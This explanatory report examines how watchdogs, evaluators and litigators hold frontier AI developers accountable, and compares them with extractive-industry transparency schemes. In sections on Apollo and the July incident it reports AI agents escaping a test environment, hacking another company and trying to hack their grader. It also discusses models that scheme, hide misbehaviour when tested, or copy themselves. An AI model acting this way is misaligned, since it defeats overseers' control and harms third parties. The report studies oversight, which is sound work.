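# How effective civil society watchdogs are at holding frontier AI developers accountable

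## Who watches frontier AI companies, and what accountability means

Civil society watchdogs are organisations outside government and industry that monitor companies and publish or act on what they find. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a small nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of breaking its own published safety policy. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the policy promised a risk rating in four categories for each new model, and OpenAI had since made three releases without publishing one. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law.

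Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Swenson (2026) noted in November, in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that the US Congress had not yet regulated the technology. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more (Fortune, 2026) to publish a safety policy and follow it. But the companies decide most of what the policy contains, and the law provides no independent check on whether they follow it, as Gallagher explains for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Nonprofits, academics and lawyers do much of the checking instead.

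### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely, to praise any organisation that behaves well. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but his definition also applies fairly easily to private companies.

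Under this definition, a company is accountable only if somebody in particular examines what it publishes and can challenge it, so publishing information is not enough. Consequences must also be possible, though they need not be formal or follow every time. Bovens counts fines and criminal penalties, but also the discomfort of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

A watchdog can usually help with the explanation and the judgement. It collects a company's statements, presses for more, compares them with the company's conduct and publishes a verdict. It cannot fine anyone or stop a release, so it depends on regulators, courts, investors, customers or employees who might quit to impose consequences. Bovens thought that consequences imposed by others could still count. Most ombudsmen and many audit offices cannot enforce their findings either, and rely on parliament to put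 pressure on the minister. But an ombudsman, unlike a charity, normally has statutory backing. Bovens was more doubtful about charities and interest groups because they often lacked the power to judge and sanction, and left it as an empirical question whether answering to them amounts to full accountability.

In the OpenAI case, California's attorney general holds the power to punish, since SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project had already made a separate accusation against OpenAI in February. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. So the group had delivered its judgement without knowing whether anyone able to act on it would.

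A company can also give up some of its own power. Meta funds an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about what users may post, and the Board's rulings on individual cases bind the company. A founding member proposes the Board as a blueprint for AI in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026), but concedes that its wider recommendations do not bind Meta and that Meta is the only contributor to the trust that pays for it. No equivalent board reviews the release of frontier models. Gallagher points out that if a developer and its critics disagree about what a safety policy requires, no independent body settles the matter before the model is released.

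### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most AI watchdogs work from documents that the companies write. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies as a result. A system card, which the developer publishes with a particular model, describes that model's tests, risks and safeguards. It is the closest thing to a report on whether the developer kept the commitments in its framework.

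Most frameworks follow an if-then pattern. Under OpenAI's older framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical danger if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model needs sufficient safeguards before release if it reaches High, and while still in development if it reaches Critical.

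METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more have joined since. By December 2025, twelve had published one. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models and some form of oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development.

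Counts like these go out of date quickly. Gallagher reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, which was one of the eight, dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

An outsider with both documents can check whether a test result reported in the card triggers a safeguard under the framework, and then look for that safeguard. This is simplest when the company has committed to a number. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on that measure. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, so even a clear number left room to argue about which models it covered. Few frameworks set such a number, and METR names only xAI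 and a smaller developer, Magic, as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

SB 53 has made accountability more complicated because some companies now have two sets of promises. OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, which it says applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also wrote a separate document for the law, which Gallagher judges much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. A watchdog therefore has to work out which document a company has broken, and regulators may be unable to enforce the more demanding one.

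### Five kinds of watchdog

AI watchdogs fall roughly into five kinds by the work they do. Some organisations do more than one kind of work.

Some watchdogs use company documents to keep a public record or to grade companies. The Midas Project's Watchtower tracker logs changes to safety policies and alleged breaches of them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition, and Anthropic ranked first in five of the six domains, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). But the same panel criticised Anthropic's military work, and AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) led with the finding that the industry as a whole was failing on "existential" threats.

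Other scorecards are narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure companies' written commitments, which may not match how carefully they behave. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) is based on a legal agreement, the memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general when it restructured in 2025. It finds that OpenAI met the minimum terms on nonprofit control, but nine of the eleven directors of the controlling foundation also sit on the board of the business.

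Investigators and campaigners produce dossiers, public statements and news stories. The Midas Project's OpenAI Files, for example, collects material on OpenAI's governance and leadership. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, the project's director discusses bringing the tactics of animal rights watchdogs to AI companies. The Midas Project lists countering "corporate propaganda" among its activities, so readers should treat its findings as advocacy and check them against the documents, most of which are public.

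The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, led a statement in November 2026 condemning the risks that Anthropic was taking. It appeared the day before the company's initial public offering, and by 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed it, including Nobel laureates. *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), also reports that the offering raised over $81 billion, more than any before it. We don't know how much it would have raised without the statement, but the investors who bought shares did not visibly penalize the company.

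Litigators take their complaints to a forum that can impose consequences. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a July incident in which AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The groups want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. Such an order would go beyond accountability in Bovens's sense, which concerns past conduct, because it would control what the companies do next.

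Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses a more familiar tool, the lawsuit, to bring one man's claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. A complaint contains only allegations, but if a case survives the early stages, the plaintiffs gain powers that a scorecard can't provide. They can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath.

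Technical evaluators test models or review a company's own tests, and publish risk assessments. METR and SecureBio both do this work; SecureBio reviews the biosecurity chapter of Anthropic's risk reports. Some now act as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes six METR staff with access to Anthropic's offices and internal tools. Embedded evaluators can see far more than a tracker can, but only because the company lets them in. In September, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

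Groups that support whistleblowers work mostly out of public view. The AI Whistleblower Initiative helps people inside AI companies get independent advice about concerns, and Psst, another nonprofit, offers tech workers legal support and a secure place to deposit information. Any disclosure that results comes from the whistleblower. These groups' clients may know things that aren't in any system card, which makes the groups important to all the other watchdogs but also makes their results hard to count.

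### The comparison with oil, gas and mining

Few AI watchdog efforts have run long enough for anyone to study their results. Campaigners have worked on oil, gas and mining for much longer. Global Witness, founded in London in 1993, investigates corruption and conflict linked to natural resources. Publish What You Pay, a coalition of civil society groups founded in 2002, campaigns for extractive companies to disclose their payments to governments. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is a global standard under which countries publish what oil, gas and mining companies pay and what the state receives. The Kimberley Process, in operation since 2003, is a certification scheme meant to keep diamonds that finance rebel groups out of legal trade. Governments run it, with industry and civil society as observers.

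In both the extractive industries and frontier AI, a few very large companies dominate and hold information that outsiders need, such as the terms of an oil contract or the results of a test on an unreleased model. The possible harm is large and falls on people who had no say. Governments are often poor supervisors. A state that depends on oil revenue has reason to go easy on the companies that provide it. The United States does not depend on AI developers in that way, but Swenson describes a president who wants to stay ahead of China and has encouraged the companies to police themselves. The comparison is useful above all because the extractive schemes have left more than twenty years of evidence, including evidence of failure.

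The first problem with the comparison is measurement. Two parties record a payment, so if a company reports paying $50 million and the treasury reports receiving $40 million, the discrepancy is obvious. AI risk has no second record to compare. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity but acknowledged in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. OpenAI's staff had to make a judgement call, and an outsider who disagrees can offer only another judgement.

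AI also changes faster than mining. A mine may operate for decades, and the EITI accepts figures that are about two years old. The three OpenAI releases in the Midas Project's complaint came out between June and September of the same year. An AI watchdog that took two years to publish a report would be describing models that most customers had stopped using.

The extractive schemes targeted governments as well as companies. Countries that join the EITI have to publish what their treasuries receive, because much of the worry was that officials were stealing or wasting the money. AI watchdogs direct most of their effort at developers. If disclosure helped in an oil-producing country, it may have done so by putting pressure on the finance ministry, and that would be weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond.

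## Four views of what watchdogs can achieve

People who follow AI watchdogs tend to hold one of four views about them. Some think publicity is enough to change how a company behaves. Others think only people working inside a developer can see enough to judge it. A third group thinks only the law can bind a developer, and a fourth sees the watchdogs themselves as a problem. The views overlap, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has supplied arguments for more than one of them.

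### Outside pressure changes what companies do

A frontier developer depends on researchers who could work for a rival, customers who could buy another model, investors who could put their money elsewhere, and regulators who could decide to intervene. Many of these people care whether the company keeps its word, so it can lose their support by breaking a public promise. But few of them have time to read a long safety policy and compare it with a system card, so a watchdog does this for them and publishes what it finds.

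The Midas Project's tracker and its complaints about OpenAI follow this reasoning. The project's director wants to borrow the tactics of animal rights groups, which have long asked individual food companies for specific pledges, such as a switch to cage-free eggs, and then publicised any failure to keep them. A specific pledge makes the argument easier to win, because it is much easier to check whether OpenAI published a risk rating for a new model than to settle whether it is careful enough.

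The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies side by side, so a low-scoring company will struggle to argue that a safeguard is impractical if a high-scoring competitor already has it.

Campaigners on natural resources reasoned in much the same way. In the late 1990s Global Witness publicised how diamonds helped pay for Angola's civil war. Jewellers sell diamonds as tokens of love, so the association with war threatened the whole trade, including firms that had never bought a stone from the rebels. Publish What You Pay reasoned that citizens of an oil-producing country could not ask where the money had gone until they knew how much had come in. If only one company published its payments, it might anger its host government and lose business to a rival that did not publish, so the coalition asked for rules that would apply to all companies at once.

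These groups therefore relied on publicity and regulation together. The same is true of the Midas Project, which accuses OpenAI of violating both SB 53 and OpenAI's own policy. A watchdog's findings can embarrass a company and also give an official a reason to act.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gives the clearest account of how the pressure reaches a company. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, X. After a few recruits do this, Amodei writes, "other companies become much more interested in X". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls the process a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it because it happens through many separate choices.

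Amodei has an interest in this argument because it helps justify Anthropic's decision to build frontier models at all. He also gives more credit to competition between companies than to watchdogs. But recruits and customers have to find out which company really does X. If they can't rely on companies' claims about themselves, they need an independent source, which watchdogs hope to be.

Believers in outside pressure can also point to the events of September 2026. In *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, Ough (2026) describes how the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Former colleagues echoed the warning, and calls for the US government to step in grew louder. That Saturday Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, with desks, access badges and the right to publish their key findings. Within hours Elon Musk and Sam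 Altman expressed support. Believers in outside pressure would expect this sequence, but it doesn't prove that public alarm caused the decision, which Amodei attributes to the speed of recent progress and a serious incident at OpenAI.

### Only inside access reveals the serious risks

Outsiders can only pressure a company over things they know about. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, thinks outsiders miss the most serious risks. Scheming means that a model covertly subverts its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend.

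Developers save versions of a model, known as checkpoints, as they train it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before the model's public release. The paper sets out three limitations of such testing that other researchers had already raised.

One problem is timing. Companies use new models internally, often long before release, and a model with harmful goals could do damage during that period. For instance, it could start unauthorised copies of itself or corrupt the training of its successor. An evaluator who first gets access to the model just before its release is too late to prevent such damage.

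Another limitation is that the danger depends on the company as much as on the model. Suppose two developers trained identical models. If one monitored every internal use and investigated any misbehavior, while the other monitored only some uses and ignored the alerts, the second would run a much greater risk, even though tests on the two finished models would give the same results.

The last limitation is evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research (2026) explained in May that a model that is capable of deception and knows when it is being tested could look harmless during an evaluation and then act differently after release. Apollo concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

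Apollo's main example is the July incident at OpenAI, in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the agents attacked targets they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks earlier, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. An evaluator inside the company might have noticed those warnings and insisted on a response. Outside evaluators had no chance to do this, because the incident happened much earlier in development than outsiders usually test a model.

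Company documents don't fill the gap, because the companies write them. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission in his September essay that, although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

METR's recent work at Anthropic is an example. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated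 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that the true figure might be 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A member of the public who read Anthropic's report carefully would still not have known how uncertain the company was.

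Amodei also wants evaluators inside every frontier developer so that they can verify any promise to slow down. The September essay proposes that companies improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. A company will be reluctant to do this if it suspects that its rivals are quietly carrying on. Amodei regards evaluators with employee-like access as the key to verifying that each company keeps its commitment, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

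Outside evaluators may also have skills that a developer lacks. Apollo Research accepts that developers will always know more about their own training runs. But detecting scheming isn't central to building a product, so developers have little commercial reason to build a large team for it. An outside organisation can bring specialists together to work across several companies. It can also study a company's confidential material and publish only its conclusion, which lets the public check a safety claim without learning the company's secrets.

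Apollo and METR have an interest in this argument because they would do the evaluations. Apollo announced a four-month pilot inside OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), less than two months after making the case for embedded evaluators. But advocates of inside access attach conditions to it. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

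### Only law can bind a company

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects most to Amodei's comparison with banking. Bank regulators work for the government, and bankers who break the rules can go to prison. METR's staff have no comparable authority, even if they have desks and badges at the company. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

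METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands, and Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone restrain it. Gyges also questions METR's financial independence. Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas "you cannot simply opt out of legally required oversight".

Gyges lists this last objection as the least serious of the four, but it applies most widely, because the deciding factor in this argument is whether the company can refuse oversight. Even if METR were larger, richer and run entirely by strangers to Anthropic, the company could still ask it to leave. Gyges doesn't think a statute is the only remedy. Anthropic could have signed a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable powers of oversight, but it chose a weaker arrangement.

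METR once disclaimed the role that Amodei now offers it. After some early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, it said in a statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". It described the work as informal pilots and asked people not to regard the models as audited. METR has far more access today, but it still cannot compel a company to do anything.

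Gyges calls the plan a "fig leaf" that looks like an attempt to escape real oversight, and rejects the common view that a weak check is better than none. The worry is that legislators will see less need for a law if they believe somebody competent is already watching Anthropic. Ough, who finds the plan intriguing, thinks it might last where the industry's other safety initiatives have not, because it could keep legislators away. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators see the two companies as trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety protocols. The suspicion has a history in other industries, where MSI Integrity, a nonprofit, spent a decade studying schemes that companies and civil society run together and concluded that they had failed to hold companies to account.

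Developers can also scale back voluntary promises. On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but judges that they fall short of Altman's pledge and look like a retreat from it. For advocates of binding law, both the praise and the criticism follow from the pledge being voluntary, which means nobody can force OpenAI to keep it.

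Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, thinks that even excellent inspection is not enough. An evaluator can find out how a failure happened, but somebody must also have the authority to say what the company has to do in response. Singh also objects to saying that the agents in the Hugging Face incident went rogue, as many people did, because this hides OpenAI's responsibility. The company gave the agents wide freedom to choose their methods and created the conditions in which they could misuse it.

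A company might try to bind itself instead, by writing a public mission into its legal structure. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) tests whether this works by comparing three developers. Google DeepMind belongs to a conventional for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, then became a hybrid that capped its investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation, which combines profit with a stated social purpose. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with a trust meant to protect its mission.

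These structures don't seem to make the three companies behave differently when their missions conflict with their finances. Lévesque, a professor of law, finds that they all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". The main cause is the cost of building AI. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, so it needs investors, and investors expect a return.

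Stock market listings will add to this pressure, according to Lévesque's announcement of the report, *Coming Soon* (2026). But they also give civil society two levers that it didn't have before:

- **Shareholder activism.** Anyone who buys shares in a listed company becomes one of its owners. Activist shareholders can question the directors, propose resolutions and try to persuade large investors to support them.
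- **Securities law.** A listed company has to make regular disclosures to investors, and US law penalises it for misleading them about anything important. If the company describes its safety practices in those disclosures, a false description could lead to an investigation or a lawsuit.

Neither lever requires the company's consent, whereas METR needs an invitation. But a company can still word its promises carefully. Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that the documents for Anthropic's share offering left the company "wiggle room" on that promise.

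Amba Kak, who helps to lead the AI Now Institute, wants to go beyond better ways of punishing companies, with "rules of the road" that address their business model. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion to settle accusations that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. In Democracy Now!'s *Now Is the Time to Regulate AI Before It's Too Late* (2026), Kak called this the least that Meta could do, and said that society could not rely on fines and lawsuits "after harms have already transpired". The rules she wants would apply even to companies that had made no promises, whereas Lévesque's levers mostly help to hold companies to promises they have made.

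### Watchdogs are themselves a problem

The watchdogs have several kinds of critics, few of whom would agree on much else. Officials worry about the rules that watchdogs promote, companies worry that their secrets will get out, and some independent critics think the watchdogs are too close to the companies.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, represents the first group. In December 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks had called Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator, but here the accusation is that leading companies ask for regulation because it would protect them from competition. Amodei's proposals would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. A company with Anthropic's revenue could easily afford to host a team of evaluators, but a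 start-up might not be able to. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had continued to advocate regulation despite accusations of regulatory capture.

This argument involves watchdogs because many of them campaign for similar rules. If the rules pass, large companies gain protection from smaller rivals and evaluators gain guaranteed work. This can happen even if everyone involved is sincere. An evaluator may believe that every frontier model needs outside assessment and also benefit from a law that requires it.

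The security blog flyingpenguin makes a more pointed version of the complaint in *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*. The post discusses a METR brief on an OpenAI model, which ended by arguing that real validation "requires deep access to internal systems". According to the blog, the failure METR described was about sixty years old. It argues that when everyone understands a problem, the company selling the faulty product is plainly responsible, but that experts who present the same problem as new, urgent and invisible from outside create a permanent job for whoever gets to look inside. The blog argues that this also suits the companies, since they decide who gets in.

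The money behind AI safety work comes from a fairly small group. Gyges says the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving is the main source of nonprofit funding in the field, and that its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges concludes that METR can't be independent of Anthropic. The same facts also support a broader complaint that a few wealthy donors can decide which risks receive attention. A donor who cares most about human extinction will tend to support groups that study it, and there may be no comparable money for people worried about their jobs or surveillance.

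Watchdogs also lack a democratic mandate. Voters can remove a legislator, and shareholders can try to remove a director, but the public has no say in who runs METR, Apollo or the Midas Project. Kak told Democracy Now! that the era of looking to technology executives and "luminaries" to settle social and political questions was over. Kak was criticising the industry, but a similar objection applies to a small group of experts who, with a company's permission, decide in private whether its models are safe enough for everyone else.

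*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats companies' practical concern about secrets as a real obstacle to outside scrutiny. Evaluators need access to a system to test it, but the developer has reason to protect its design from competitors and thieves. Evaluators also need to keep some of their tests private, because a developer that saw the questions beforehand could train the model to answer them.

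A leak from a frontier developer could speed up AI development as well as hurt the company's profits. When Anthropic removed material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation suits Anthropic, but the risk should also concern anyone who thinks that AI is advancing too fast, since a watchdog that published a company's best research methods would help every other company catch up.

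The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, takes a milder position. It says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but cannot replace them. In its view, internal teams know their own systems deeply, while outsiders offer independence, specialist skills and a fresh perspective. It thinks outside assessments are most valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability or when the developer is trying out a new safeguard. Under this arrangement, an outside assessor would act as a specialist consultant to the company, which would still make the decisions.

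### Where the views part

The four views disagree on five points:

1. **Whether published information changes conduct.** If companies behave better once outsiders publish what they do, the case for outside pressure is strong, and if they carry on as before, the case for binding law is stronger.
2. **What watchdogs can see.** If outsiders can detect the serious risks from public documents and released models, outside pressure may be enough, and if they can't, Apollo and METR are right to insist on inside access.
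3. **Who pays them.** If watchdogs can raise enough money from people with no stake in AI companies, both outside pressure and inside access become more credible, and if they can't, the critics of their narrow funding have a good case.
4. **Whom they speak for.** If watchdogs represent the people whom AI affects, they have a good claim to put pressure on companies, and if they mainly represent their donors and their own profession, the critics who call them unaccountable are right.
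5. **Whether they get captured.** If evaluators stay independent while they work closely with a company, inside access can succeed, and if they come to serve the company's interests, Gyges is right that only a check the company cannot refuse will do.

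## Does publishing information change conduct? The record in oil, gas and mining

Advocates of outside pressure assume that companies will behave differently once outsiders can see what they are doing. That assumption has been tested longest in oil, gas and mining. Campaigners won much of what they asked for, first a voluntary international scheme and later laws in several rich countries, and researchers have had time to study the results. The voluntary scheme made a great deal of information public, but the evidence that it reduced corruption is weak. The laws seem to have changed what companies paid, though at some cost to the companies they covered.

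### Why one company could not disclose alone

In December 1999 Global Witness published *A Crude Awakening*, a report on Angola, where oil revenue was disappearing while the country fought a civil war. Foreign oil companies paid taxes, royalties and "signature bonuses" (one-off fees for the right to explore an area) to the Angolan state. Global Witness asked the companies to publish these payments so that outsiders could trace the missing money.

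In February 2001 BP promised to publish its payments to the Angolan government. It backed down after Sonangol, the state oil company, sent a letter threatening to end its contract and copied the letter to other oil companies working in the country.

The threat worked because BP had acted by itself, and Angola could have given its fields to a rival. The public would have gained little, since BP's figures alone would not have shown how much the state had received in total. If every company had published its figures, Angola could not have punished them all, because it needed companies to pump its oil.

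Later research fits this account. *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments* (Healy and Serafeim, 2015) found that oil and gas firms very rarely disclosed their payments voluntarily. When governments announced rules requiring disclosure, the affected firms' share prices fell. Managers and investors apparently both thought disclosure was expensive for the disclosing company.

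A frontier AI developer deciding whether to publish an alarming test result is in a similar position, though it would worry about losing customers, rather than an oil field, to a rival that discloses less.

Publish What You Pay wanted rich countries to solve the problem with laws covering every extractive company listed on their stock exchanges. The British government preferred a voluntary scheme, and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) in September 2002. Governments, companies and civil society groups agreed on its principles at a conference in Lancaster House, London, in June 2003.

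The EITI moved the decision to disclose from individual companies to host governments. Once a country joins, all the oil, gas and mining companies that make significant payments there have to report, so no company is alone in disclosing. A government also has little reason to punish a company for answering the government's own request. But governments with something to hide can decline to join. Angola, whose secrecy had prompted the campaign, did not join until 2022.

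Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, in *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success*, show that membership was uneven. By early 2016 the scheme had 51 member countries, but in the Middle East and North Africa only two oil states, Iraq and Yemen, had ever joined. Using 2013 figures, they found that among countries where natural resources made up more than a fifth of the economy, about 60% of those with modest resource income per person were members, compared with 33% of those with more than $1,000 per person. Countries that depended on foreign aid were among the keenest to join, probably because membership impressed donors, whose approval mattered less to governments that could live on oil income.

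### How the EITI checks the figures

A member country goes through a cycle:

1. The government sets up a multi-stakeholder group, the national committee of officials, company representatives and civil society members. The committee writes a work plan and decides which companies and payments the report will cover.
2. Companies report what they paid to the state. Tax offices, ministries and other public bodies report what they received.
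3. An independent administrator, often an accounting firm, compares the two sets of figures and asks both sides to explain any differences. This is the reconciliation.
4. The committee publishes the figures, along with any gaps that remain and recommendations for fixing their causes.
5. The EITI's international secretariat carries out a validation, in which its staff review evidence that the committee supplies and consult the people involved. The EITI's international board then decides how far the country meets the standard. Each country has to go through this at least every three years.
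6. The board can suspend a country that falls short, and can expel one that misses its deadlines for improvement.

Countries were slow to comply with the EITI, typically taking about four years to move from candidacy to full compliance under the older rules. The EITI tightened its validation system in 2016, partly because some governments seemed content to remain candidates indefinitely. It can punish a country only by damaging its reputation, and that threat may weaken once the country has won approval. Rustad and colleagues describe research suggesting that Liberia and Azerbaijan were governed slightly better before the EITI declared them compliant than afterwards. The researchers explained this by arguing that expulsion had become unlikely, since the EITI wanted more compliant countries.

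Suppose a mining company reports paying $105 million in taxes and royalties, and the state reports receiving $98 million. Reconciliation would show the administrator the $7 million gap, and someone would then have to explain it. There may be an innocent reason, such as a payment that the company recorded in December and the treasury in January, or an official may have stolen the money.

Suppose the same government owns a licence worth $500 million and sells it for $200 million because the buyer has bribed the minister. The company reports paying $200 million, and the state reports receiving the same amount. Reconciliation finds no discrepancy, even though the public has lost $300 million, more than forty times as much as in the first case.

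Reconciliation therefore checks whether two accounts match, but not whether the price was fair, so a competent thief will steal by underpricing the licence. To catch the minister, an outsider would need to know what the licence was worth and who really owned the company that bought it. The EITI has since added requirements on licences, contracts and owners, partly because critics complained that it covered only revenue.

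AI watchdogs face the same limitation when they compare a system card with a safety framework. If a company promises little and does only what it promised, the two documents will match.

Still, a consistency check can be useful. *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) using the Bayesian Corruption Indicator* (Fenton Villar, 2021) cites an estimate that EITI reporting in Nigeria uncovered nearly $10 billion in missing taxes and royalties. But two of the studies that Rustad and colleagues review concluded that the EITI had not driven Nigeria's reforms, which were already under way, and that the president had used the scheme to win goodwill in the West. The process stalled for some time after its first reports.

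### What happened in countries that joined

In *Has the EITI been successful*, Lujala, Rustad and Le Billon (2017) reviewed all 50 evaluations of the EITI that researchers had produced by early 2017. They concluded that the scheme had spread transparency as a norm and established regular reporting, but found little evidence that corruption had generally fallen among its members.

The same three researchers give detailed counts in their longer article covering 45 of these studies. They recorded each study's conclusion on each goal it examined as a success, a failure, a mixed result or too early to judge.

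| Goal of the EITI | Studies that found success |
|---|---|
| Spread transparency as a norm | 17 of 19 |
| Establish a clear standard | 6 of 7 |
| Improve national reporting | 11 of 15 |
| Improve public understanding and debate | 2 of 14 |
| Increase public revenue by reducing corruption | 2 of 13 |
| Increase investment and aid | 5 of 7 |
| Improve governance and living standards | 0 of 10 |

Most studies concluded that the EITI had succeeded in getting information published. Far fewer concluded that the public had understood or debated it, and few found that corruption had fallen. However, most of the studies that examined investment and aid found that they rose in member countries. A government could therefore benefit from joining without reducing corruption.

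The researchers suggest some reasons for the lack of public debate. The reports gave national totals, while people living near a mine wanted to know about their own district. Different groups also had very different ideas about who should get the money, so no single audience was waiting for the figures.

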